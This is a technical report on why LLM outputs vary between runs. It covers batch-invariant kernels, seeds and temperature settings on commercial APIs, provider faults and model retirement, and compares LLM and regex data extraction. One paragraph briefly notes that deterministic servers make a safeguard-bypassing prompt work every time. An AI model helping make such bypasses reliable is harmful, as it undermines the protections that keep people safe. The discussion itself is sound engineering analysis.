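According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its batch-invariance feature was still in beta in late November 2026. The feature runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel chips. An earlier release of vLLM needed NVIDIA's H or B series. The developers have tested the feature on several dozen models, including DeepSeek-V3 and R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and members of the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families. Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman experiment, is not on the list,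 though unlisted models may also work. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* gives examples for Llama and for both dense and mixture-of-experts Qwen3 models. SGLang's deterministic mode supports prefix caching with most attention software, but not with FlashInfer, a common option.

Neither project documents how much the mode reduces speed. The most thorough measurements from late 2026 are in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested recent versions of both programs. The larger models in its tests were Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

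| Measured by | Set-up | Cost compared with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, September 2025 | vLLM, Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 62% more time |
| Gond and colleagues, 2026 | SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B, one H100 | 24–36% fewer tokens per second |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B, one H100 | 39–49% higher median response time |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | SGLang, larger models, four H100s | 1.59–6.34 times the time per token |
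| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | vLLM, larger models, four H100s | 2.83–10.3 times the time per token |

The slowdowns for Llama-3.1-8B are closer than they look, since losing 24 to 36 percent of throughput means the same work takes 32 to 56 percent longer. The ratios for the larger models are much higher partly because the slower deterministic server could not keep up with heavy loads, so requests waited longer and longer in the queue. Xin and colleagues therefore retested with loads that each server could handle. In the two cases they describe, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as the researchers' own repeatable system.

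Gond and colleagues suggest that the slowdown may be why operators mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification. Another use is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Training can fail if the program that generates the answers and the program that trains the model on them compute different probabilities for the same answers.

In deterministic mode, the server's text no longer depends on its load. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through SGLang at three levels of load. With default settings, Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the numbers were 484 and 16. With deterministic mode on, both models returned the same text for every problem at all three levels.

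### Keeping the fast kernels

Many fast kernels already add numbers in an order that does not depend on the batch. According to Xin and colleagues, the order still changes because the server picks a different kernel, or different settings for the same kernel, as the batch size changes. Their system, Detent, analyses the code that makes this choice and finds the few values through which the batch affects it (six for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B). Detent fixes these values before the server starts, at settings tuned for the expected traffic. Fixing them and rewriting a few kernels made the output batch-invariant and raised the typical time per token by 8 to 11 percent over the default.

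Settings tuned for one workload can be slow on another. When the researchers used settings chosen for short chats to process long documents, Qwen3-30B-A3B took up to 4.17 times as long per token as with the right settings. The operator can retune, but new settings may change the order in which numbers are added and therefore the text. A company that relies on repeatable output would have to treat retuning like a software update.

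A server can also keep every batch the same shape. Most kernels add numbers in the same order for every batch of a given size, wherever a request sits in it, so the server can run every batch at, say, 32 rows and fill the empty rows with dummy data. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15 to 324 percent more throughput with this padding than with batch-invariant inference, and works best on busy servers where every request has to be repeatable. *BlockLock* (2026), which also fixes the shape of the batch, added 5.4 to 6.9 percent to vLLM's response time on two Qwen3 models, while vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubled the response time.

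### Generating fast and checking afterwards

Gond and colleagues designed their system, LLM-42, around the fact that flips are rare. It generates tokens with the normal fast kernels, then checks them in groups of fixed size. Because the text already exists, the model can process all the positions in a group at once, as it does with a prompt, which is far faster than generating them one by one. The fixed group size ensures that the check always adds numbers in the same order.

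Suppose a reply so far reads "Payment is due", and the fast kernels continue it with "within 30 days":

```
Fast generation:   within   30    days
Check:             within   one
Server keeps:      within   one
```

The check gives "one" as the top token after "within". The server keeps "within", replaces "30" with "one", discards "days" and goes back to fast generation. If all three tokens had matched, it would have kept them along with a fourth that the check computed. Every check therefore yields at least one new token, and the customer receives only checked text. The server also replaces the stored results from fast generation with those from the check, because rounding errors in the fast results could affect later tokens.

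Small groups use the GPU inefficiently, but a mismatch in a large group wastes more work. In one test, the server recomputed 6.81 percent of tokens with groups of 32 and 46.41 percent with groups of 256. Gond and colleagues check short stretches from several requests together, which keeps most of the efficiency of large groups while avoiding most of the extra recomputation.

LLM-42's main advantage is that a customer can ask for determinism on a single request. SGLang produced 931 tokens per second with 11 requests running when none needed determinism. When one of the 11 did, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch to 415 tokens per second, while LLM-42 produced 911. LLM-42 therefore suits a server that handles mostly chat and a few audited decisions.

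LLM-42 is less suited to a document pipeline, where every record may have to be repeatable. Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and compared it with Detent. When only 2 percent of requests needed determinism, LLM-42's median response time was 15 to 20 percent longer than Detent's. When all requests needed it, LLM-42's median was about four to five times as long. The LLM-42 prototype pauses every request on the server during a check, which helps explain the difference.

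Chu and colleagues reduce the number of checks. Their system, MarginGate, looks at the logit gap after each token and runs the check only if the gap is below a threshold. To set the threshold, they tried several values on a set of mathematics problems and took the lowest one at which every text matched the reference. These are results for a batch of eight:

| Model | Threshold | Steps checked | Extra time, MarginGate | Extra time, LLM-42 |
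|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 18.56% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 15.05% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 49.50% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

On the reasoning model in the last row, MarginGate had to check half the steps and was slower than checking every step. Part of the slowdown comes from the prototype, which has to restart generation whenever a check finds a mismatch. The savings also shrink on busier servers. With a batch of 64, MarginGate added 73.6 percent to Llama-3.1-8B's time.

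The threshold was chosen by testing, so it does not strictly guarantee identical text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest measured shift in a logit was 0.91. A flip can happen only when the gap is at most twice the largest shift, so a threshold of about 1.8 should have been enough, but 1.7 percent of the texts still differed at a threshold of 2. Shifts larger than the measured maximum evidently occur, and one on a new document could cause a flip even at a threshold of 4.

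### Higher precision

An operator can also make the disturbances smaller by computing in float32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no flips in 32,640 steps with float32, which they say takes roughly twice the memory and computation of the 16-bit formats. LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, also does the arithmetic in float32, but it stores most of the weights in bfloat16 and converts each layer's weights just before using them. This takes 34 percent less memory than storing everything in float32, but it is slow because the GPU has to write out and read back a full-size copy of the weights for every token. In Chu and colleagues' tests on five models, LayerCast increased the running time by between 133 and 374 percent.

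Higher precision makes flips rare, but only exact agreement rules them out. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the logit gap at 2.6 million steps. About 1 percent of the gaps were below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 was below 0.001. For small gaps, the share of steps with a gap below a given size is roughly proportional to that size, so disturbances a tenth as large cause about a tenth as many flips.

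### Training the model to avoid near-ties

All these repairs change how the server runs the model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model instead, by training it to leave wider gaps between its top two tokens. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. They added a penalty for small gaps:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \max\bigl(0,\; m - (z_1 - z_2)\bigr)$$

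Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two highest logits, and $m$ is the gap the researchers wanted between them. In their main test $m$ was 1.5, twice the level of disturbance that 99.9 percent of steps stayed within. With that value, a gap of 0.5 added a penalty of 1, and a gap of 2 added none.

They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems with this penalty and compared it with the same model trained on those problems without it. The share of answers that differed between a batch of one and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, but the share of problems solved also fell, from 35.9 to 33.1 percent. Weaker penalties lowered accuracy by 1.3 and 2.4 points and left more answers that differed between batch sizes. The 1.3-point drop was small enough to be due to chance.

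This kind of training cannot guarantee determinism. The penalty makes small gaps less common but does not rule them out, and the rounding disturbances stay as large as before. The median gap at which flips occurred was 0.125 both with and without the penalty. Pushing for larger gaps damages the model, because some near-ties are between two good continuations, such as "Queens" and "New York City". In another experiment, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 7.5 percent with a target gap of 1.5 and by 39.5 percent with a target gap of 3.

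The gain did not carry over to programming tasks either, so a model trained this way on invoices might be no more consistent on contracts. The researchers trained only small models, with about half a billion weights or fewer. They also found that ordinary training on the relevant kind of text, without a penalty, cut flips by 22 percent and improved the model's predictions.

### Other GPUs, new software and changed prompts

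A batch-invariant server repeats its output only while the rest of the system stays the same. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found bit-identical results when runs used the same GPU model, software versions, number format and kernels, and number of GPUs sharing the model. Even then, some models with weights compressed to integers varied. Xin and colleagues note that a server using the compressed 8-bit format FP8 may choose a single scaling factor for the whole batch, so other people's requests affect the result even before any sums are rounded.

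Batch-invariant kernels do not by themselves remove the variation that comes from the number of GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics in 12 configurations, with one, two, four or eight GPUs and three batch sizes. Ordinary kernels gave 12 different texts per problem on average, and batch-invariant kernels still gave 7.87. The paper's own kernels gave one. They add numbers in a fixed tree, for example

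```
((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + ((5 + 6) + (7 + 8))
```

Two GPUs can each compute half of this sum, or four GPUs can each add one pair, without changing how the numbers are grouped.

Getting the same text from different chips is harder. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100 with ordinary bfloat16 kernels. Depending on the model and the test, the text differed between at least two of the chips on 31 to 100 percent of problems. This happens partly because NVIDIA's library picks different kernels for different chips, and partly because the fast circuits for multiplying matrices round their intermediate results in undocumented ways that vary between generations. LayerCast reduced the share of differing texts to 0.51 percent or less.

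Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, avoids those circuits, does the arithmetic in standard float32, and adds numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices. Its matrix multiplications gave identical bits on all three chips, and it ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Across 12 combinations of model and test, only one problem still produced different text, because of an attention kernel that the researchers had not replaced. They have not tested chips from other manufacturers.

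Software updates can also change the text, so a company that wants to rerun a request years later and get the same text would have to keep the old software and a suitable GPU as well as the model.

None of these methods makes the model less sensitive to its prompt, and the prompt can change without anyone noticing. Llama-3.2's standard template inserts a date into the instructions before the user's text. Cooper and colleagues found that when a test ran past midnight, the new date could change the output for more than a third of prompts that had otherwise been stable. They fixed the date for their experiments, and a company comparing today's extraction with last month's would have to do the same.

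### Does determinism hide what a model might say?

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that deterministic inference is the wrong goal because it hides other answers the model might give. According to the paper, this makes models look more reliable than they are. A model can pass a test on its one fixed answer and still fail often when someone rewords the question. A safety test that runs each prompt once may miss occasional dangerous replies. Some methods, such as asking a model to solve a problem several times and taking the most common answer, also rely on varied outputs.

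These are good reasons not to judge a model by one greedy answer, but they are not arguments against repeatable arithmetic, because a seeded sampler can still give varied replies. In SGLang's deterministic mode, different seeds give different replies, and the same seed gives the same reply each time. The sampler computes a random-looking number for each candidate token from the seed, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. Ordinary sampling on a shared server can vary with the batch, because the software draws random numbers for all the requests together.

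Variation from batching also shows little of the range of answers a model can give. If a model gives April a probability of 70 percent and March 30 percent, greedy decoding will return April every time, because rounding differences are far too small to close that gap. Sampling with many seeds would return March in about three runs out of ten. Batching changes the output only at near-ties, so removing its effects hides very little of the variation that *Stochastic CHAOS* says testers should see.

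One of the paper's objections does apply to repeatable servers. If an attacker finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, it will work every time. Varying the seed would make the attack less reliable, and the operator could record each seed to keep the replies reproducible.

In SGLang, seeded replies can still change depending on the other requests in the batch. Xin and colleagues found that the replies stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling, but changed in all 20 tests when one other request used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. Their own system avoids this by accepting only requests that use seeded temperature sampling.

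## Fixed seeds and pinned versions on commercial APIs

Only companies that run the model themselves can use the repeatable servers described so far. When a company uses a model through an API, the provider chooses the chips and the server software, and other customers' traffic affects the batch. The customer can choose only the prompt, the model version and, for some models, a temperature and a seed.

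### Which settings the providers still offer

OpenAI and Anthropic are withdrawing the temperature setting from their newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to leave it out unless they have turned off the model's reasoning, which is impossible with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its API dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts a temperature for any Claude model. Earlier versions return an error only for a non-default temperature on Claude 4.7 or later, or on Claude Mythos Preview. Google still accepts a temperature and a seed on at least one recent model. Sample code in Google Cloud's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, the Japanese edition of its guide to these settings, sets the temperature to 0 and the seed to 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

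| Models | Can the customer set the temperature to zero? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude 4.7 and later, Claude Mythos Preview | No |
| Claude 4.6 and earlier | Only through older API versions |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Yes |

Where an API does not let customers choose greedy decoding, they cannot remove intentional non-determinism. OpenAI also tells customers in its guide to stop requesting token probabilities when reasoning is on. They then cannot use the probabilities from one run to spot answers that might change on the next, as Fu and colleagues suggest.

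OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, ignores any temperature sent to Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A program written for an older Claude model could keep requesting a temperature of zero without getting it or seeing an error, so some customers may not notice that the setting has gone. Even when the setting worked, it did less than many developers assumed. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's migration guide, a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs.

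Providers are just as cautious in what they promise about seeds. Google offers a "best effort" to return the same response, and Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* states that deterministic output is not guaranteed. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes the output with a fixed seed as "(mostly) deterministic". Anthropic does not offer a seed.

OpenAI introduced a second aid in 2023, the system fingerprint, a code in each reply that identifies the configuration of its servers. OpenAI said at the time that it might update that configuration a few times a year. If both the text and the fingerprint changed, the customer would know that the servers might be responsible. But Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warned in 2025 that some variation was "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint were the same.

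OpenAI's guide still described seeds and fingerprints in June 2026, but only for Chat Completions, its older interface. A customer in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that OpenAI has marked the seed parameter as deprecated in Chat Completions and that the newer Responses interface doesn't have one. OpenAI recommends Responses for GPT-6. In another thread, *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, a user says that fingerprints were missing or broken on all models but one. Forum posts are weak evidence, and the second is undated, but they give a company reason to check that the API's replies contain a fingerprint before it builds a procedure that depends on one.

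None of the three providers documents a deterministic mode like those in vLLM and SGLang. *Randomness in large language models* (Vilhuber, 2026) concludes that exact reproduction is generally impossible on proprietary APIs and advises researchers to treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution instead of fixed measurements.

### Nine hundred calls to GPT-4.1 mini

An October 2026 test by the German consultancy trendig shows how much variation can remain when a customer uses every available setting. According to its *LLM Testing*, trendig made 900 calls to the 14 April 2025 snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt asked for three one-sentence reasons why a flaky test (a software test that sometimes fails for no obvious reason) might pass on a second try.

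In the main comparison, trendig made 100 calls at each of six settings. It sent them one after another so that its own requests would not share a batch, though other customers' requests still could. It counted two replies as different if any character differed:

| Setting | Different replies in 100 |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0, no seed | 27 |
| Temperature 0, same seed every time | 30 |
| Temperature 0, new seed every time | 27 |
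| Temperature 1, no seed | 100 |
| Temperature 1, same seed every time | 26 |
| Temperature 1, new seed every time | 100 |

Ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing did not change any of these counts, so the replies differed in their words.

At a temperature of zero, the seed made no real difference, since greedy decoding involves no random draw. The gap between 27 and 30 is small enough to be chance. At a temperature of 1, the seed had a large effect. Without a fixed seed, every reply was different. With one, the most common reply appeared 13 times, but there were still 26 versions.

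The replies at temperature zero diverged at a few specific points. Without a seed, 99 of the 100 were identical for the first 84 characters. The largest group of identical replies then fell to 71, to 36 and finally to 22. This fits the explanation that near-ties between tokens cause the variation. About half of the group diverged at the drop from 71 to 36, so the model's top two tokens must have been almost exactly tied there. In the Feynman experiment, by contrast, only 8 of 1,000 replies took the less common continuation at the first split.

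### Why a seed does not fix the text

A seed fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities to which the software applies them. In the customer-support example, at a temperature of 1, `lookup_order` has a logit of 2.5 and covers the line from 0 to 0.637. Suppose the seed produces the number 0.635, which selects `lookup_order`. On the next run the request lands in a different batch, and rounding lowers that logit by one bfloat16 step, to about 2.484. Now `lookup_order` covers only 0 to 0.633. The seed produces 0.635 again, and the software picks `escalate_case`:

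```
First run:    boundary 0.637    draw 0.635    lookup_order
Second run:   boundary 0.633    draw 0.635    escalate_case
```

Greedy decoding would have picked `lookup_order` both times, because its lead of 1.15 over the runner-up is far too large for one rounding step to close. Seeded sampling can change the token even when one token is much more likely than the others, if the draw falls near a boundary. The chance is only about 0.4 percent in this example, but a similar risk arises at every token.

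trendig could not see inside OpenAI's servers, so its test does not prove that batching caused the variation. If OpenAI had served the model from several types of chip, for example, the counts might have looked much the same.

The test shows that a fixed seed and a temperature of zero do not guarantee identical text on this API, but it is weak evidence of how often other tasks would vary. Many wordings would answer trendig's prompt equally well, so its outputs may vary more than those of a task with one correct answer, such as extracting the date from an invoice. The counts also do not show how often the reasons changed rather than just their wording. The test used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025 that does not reason before it answers, so the results may not apply to other kinds of models.

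GPT-6 Astra and the newest Claude models don't accept a temperature of zero, so nobody can repeat that part of the test on them. The nearest measurement from 2026 is Arnob's *LLM regression testing*, which ran one model ten times at a temperature of 0.7 on the same 150 mathematics problems without changing anything. Accuracy ranged from 81.3 to 86.0 percent, a difference of seven problems. In 22 percent of the pairs of runs, the scores differed by at least three percentage points, which a tester could easily mistake for the effect of an update. A paired test, which compares two runs problem by problem, did not flag any of those differences as real. A company that checks a hosted model for changes should therefore compare individual records as well as the average.

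### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

The output of a hosted model can also get worse while the model stays the same. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how this happened in August and September 2025, when three faults in Anthropic's servers overlapped.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version of the service that would take prompts of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. After a routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic spread its traffic, the share rose to 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August, as InfoQ (2025) reported. Once a customer's request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

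The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault affected how the servers chose tokens. Samplers often consider only the most probable tokens, and Anthropic's servers found these with a fast, approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable candidates. But a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method drop the most probable token. In the customer-support example, dropping `lookup_order` would raise the chance of `escalate_case` from 20 to 56 percent, and greedy decoding would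 always choose `escalate_case`. Ordinary rounding changes a greedy choice only when the top tokens are nearly tied, but this fault could change it even when one token was much more probable than the rest.

Anthropic had come close to finding the compiler fault months earlier. In December 2024 its engineers noticed that the servers occasionally dropped the top token at a temperature of zero, and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, which could cause two parts of the calculation to rank different tokens highest. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix this and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding the compiler fault. With that fault, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could also come and go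 depending on which operations ran before or after it, or whether debugging tools were on.

Users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. The company had identified the causes and put fixes in place by 12 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

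Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed the faults. The tests were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company did not run them continuously on the live systems customers used, which it has since promised to do. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong. Some users had suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times. The company denied this, saying that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025).

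A customer's own regression test might have missed the first fault as well. With 0.8 percent of requests affected, a test of 300 invoices would include two or three affected requests on average, and the model might still have read the dates on those invoices correctly. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so a whole test run might also have avoided the faulty servers.

Customers who rent a finished product also depend on the provider for its settings and instructions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company's coding tool got worse in March and April 2026 because of a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep replies short. None of the three affected customers who called the API directly, since they supply their own settings and instructions. Anthropic again could not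 reproduce the problems in its tests at first.

### Aliases, snapshots and retirement dates

Providers also change models on purpose, and customers have more control over this kind of version drift. A provider releases each version of a model as a snapshot, often with a date in its name, such as `gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14`. It may also offer an alias, a name that points to the newest snapshot. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release, according to the company's *Models overview*. A customer using an alias could therefore get a different model without changing its own code.

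A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic says that from the 4.6 generation onwards it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, `gpt-6-astra`, which has no date. OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version, but does not say whether this name could later point to a newer one. Even a fixed snapshot does not protect customers from server faults, as Sonnet 4 users found in 2025.

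Providers eventually retire model snapshots. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and gave exactly that for Claude Opus 4.5, announcing on 23 November 2026 that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster change. Yet on 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including their mini versions. The snapshot that trendig tested will shut down on 14 January 2027. After that, nobody can repeat the test through the standard API, though OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity.

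Other companies that host the same model may retire it on a different schedule. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, gives an end-of-life date of no earlier than 8 September 2027 for that model on Amazon's cloud.

Suppose the accounts department validated its invoice reader on Claude Opus 4.5 at a temperature of zero and now has 60 days to move to another model. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5, which does not accept a temperature setting. The department has to rerun each stored invoice several times, because the outputs may vary, and someone has to check every date that changed. The new model may have corrected an old error or introduced a new one. If it reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March instead of 3 April, payments to that supplier will go out on different days, even though the model's average accuracy may be no lower. In regulated industries, the switch may also trigger formal change-control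 procedures.

Anthropic's API returns an error for a retired model, so an auditor who questions a 2026 payment in 2028 may be unable to rerun the original request. The department would then have to rely on its own records of what it sent and received. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from models they are studying. It has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make old models available again, but has not set a date.

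### Keeping the old version

A company that uses a regex library can decide when to retire it. The company can store a copy, along with the operating system and other software the library needs, and run it for as long as it has a suitable machine. The library's developers may stop fixing security flaws, which is a good reason to upgrade eventually, but the company can run the old and new versions side by side for as long as it likes.

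An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, offers much of the same control if the company runs it on its own machines:

| | Regex library | Open-weight model run in-house | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides when the version changes? | The owner | The owner | The provider, once it retires the snapshot |
| Who controls the server software and chips? | The owner | The owner | The provider |
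| Can other requests change the output? | No | Yes, unless the server is batch-invariant | Yes |
| What does rerunning an old request require? | The old software and rules | The old weights, server software and a suitable GPU | A snapshot that the provider still offers, and the text may still differ |

A company that downloads the weights also has to pay for GPUs, run the server in a deterministic mode, and keep a GPU of the original type working, which may be harder than storing the weights.

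## Replacing regular expressions with a model for data extraction

A language model can usually read layouts that no regex was written for, but some of the values it extracts may change when it processes the same documents again. Researchers who compare rules with a model usually measure accuracy but not whether a rerun gives the same values. Versteeg, De Bruin and colleagues (2026), in *Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports*, measured both on the same documents.

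### Accuracy of rules and models

The documents were 50 reports from NICE, the British body that assesses whether medicines are worth their price. Versteeg and colleagues recorded 14 items by hand for each assessment, such as its date, the treatment that NICE compared the medicine with, and the final recommendation. Some reports contained more than one assessment, so the team recorded 840 values from 60 assessments. They then extracted the items with hand-written rules and with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. They managed to write rules for only ten of the 14 items.

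The rules got the assessment date and the report's identifier right in all 50 reports. They did much worse on items that NICE words differently from report to report. They made 38 errors on the comparison treatment, and in 30 of those they returned nothing although the report named one. This is the same failure as the empty date field on the new supplier's invoice.

The model gave the right meaning for 88 to 98 percent of values on 12 of the 14 items, and for a little over 70 percent on the other two. It missed one of the 60 assessments entirely, which counted as an error on every item, including the date. For the comparison treatment, its typical error was to add treatments that the report mentioned but that NICE did not consider the most relevant. Such an error is harder to notice than an empty field because the value looks correct.

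Other comparisons also favour the model, by margins that depend on how regular the documents are and how much work went into the rules. Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values*, extracted blood-pressure ratios from 1,342 Portuguese reports on heart examinations. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Who labels best?*, extracted 14 fields from 2,923 German hospital reports on lung scans. Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025), in *What Are the Facts?*, searched 400 Slovak criminal verdicts for the passage that describes what the offender did. Two of the teams used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of returned values that are right) with recall (the share of existing values that the method finds) and has a maximum of 1.

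| Documents | Measure | Rules | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reports | F1 for finding a measurement | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Lung scan reports | F1 across all fields | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Criminal verdicts | Passages at least 95% identical to the human choice | 89.5% | 91.75% |

Using regexes built from a short, hand-made list of opening and closing phrases, Bendová and colleagues found the passage in only 40.5 percent of verdicts. They raised this to 97 percent by collecting 40 opening phrases from the verdicts themselves and allowing for stray spaces and line breaks. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 model found a passage in 98.75 percent. It could not process five verdicts, either because they were too long or because a safety filter blocked them, probably over mentions of drugs.

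Models have the clearest advantage over regular expressions when the text contains wording that developers did not foresee. In the heart reports, doctors had typed ",93", "089" and "0, 75", and models returned 0.93, 0.89 and 0.75. A developer could write a pattern for each of these errors, but only after seeing it. Bendová and colleagues also tested the model on 200 unusual verdicts, including some in which their regexes had found nothing. It returned almost exactly the right passage for 84 percent of them.

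A company can also keep its rules and use the model only where they fail. Fink and colleagues' rules accepted a field if it matched the reporting template exactly and flagged it if a doctor had edited the wording. Sending only the flagged fields to a model raised the F1 score to 0.99. The rules had flagged 769 of 40,922 fields, so rerunning the model could change at most 1.9 percent of the values. The test somewhat favored the rules, because the researchers assumed every unflagged value was correct, but they checked 400 of those values against a radiologist's reading and found no errors by the rules.

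### How often a rerun gives the same value

Versteeg and colleagues repeated the whole extraction later with the same files and instructions. Of the 840 values, 19 differed between the runs, five of them only in word order or punctuation. The two runs therefore agreed on 97.7 percent of values as raw text and 98.3 percent in meaning. This gap is small compared with the one Atil and colleagues found in 2024, when GPT-4o never produced the same text in all ten runs but nearly always gave the same answer. Versteeg and colleagues had limited the model to fixed options for some items, which left less room for rewording.

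The 14 changes in meaning mostly affected items that call for judgment. Four concerned the comparison treatment, and one changed NICE's final recommendation. Three came from assessments that the model misidentified in only one of the two runs. None of the rest involved a date or an identifier, so the model was also stable on the fields that the rules had extracted perfectly.

The 19 differences were spread over 11 of the 50 reports. About 2 percent of the individual values changed, but 22 percent of the reports contained at least one change.

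A single rerun of one older model is weak evidence. Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested repetition more thoroughly, though they did not compare the models with a regex. They asked 12 models ten yes-or-no questions about the clinic notes of each of 100 lung patients, and asked each question ten times. They measured repeat agreement, the share of the ten runs that gave the most common answer. It was close to 100 percent for all models run at a temperature of zero. Reasoning models, which ran at a fixed temperature of 1, scored between 93 and 100 percent, depending on the question.

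With 93 percent agreement, two single runs can still disagree on roughly 13 percent of notes if all the notes are equally unstable. The figure falls to roughly 7 percent if a few notes are toss-ups and the rest never change.

The most consistent models were not the most accurate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the test, gave almost perfectly consistent answers but got only 70.2 percent of questions right. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b got 97.5 percent right, slightly above the 96.2 percent average of three specialist doctors. A company that chose a model only for its consistency across repeated runs could end up with the least accurate one.

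Agreement between runs falls when the model has to decide what to list. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) compares two runs on 50 court judgments, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. Their agreement, measured by F1 score, was 78.3 percent on the legal issues in each judgment and 73.2 percent on the documents cited. Two human experts agreed with each other more closely, at 88.1 and 97.1 percent. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, three older models repeated 76 to 91 percent of background facts about medical studies from one session to the next, but only 45 to 66 percent of the studies' outcomes.

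On simpler tasks, the model can be more consistent than people. *Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction* measured agreement on veterinary records with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Repeated runs of GPT-4o scored 0.98 at a temperature of zero and 0.93 at a temperature of 1, while pairs of human readers scored 0.8. A model may therefore be more consistent than the clerks it replaces, but it can't be more consistent than a regex, which always returns the same output for the same input.

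Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they are still less reliable than they are accurate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. That drop reflects both non-determinism and sensitivity to small changes in the input, so it does not show how often a model would extract a different date from an unchanged invoice. Most of the wrong answers also came from misreading images. People working alone with pen and paper got 90.8 percent of the original questions right.

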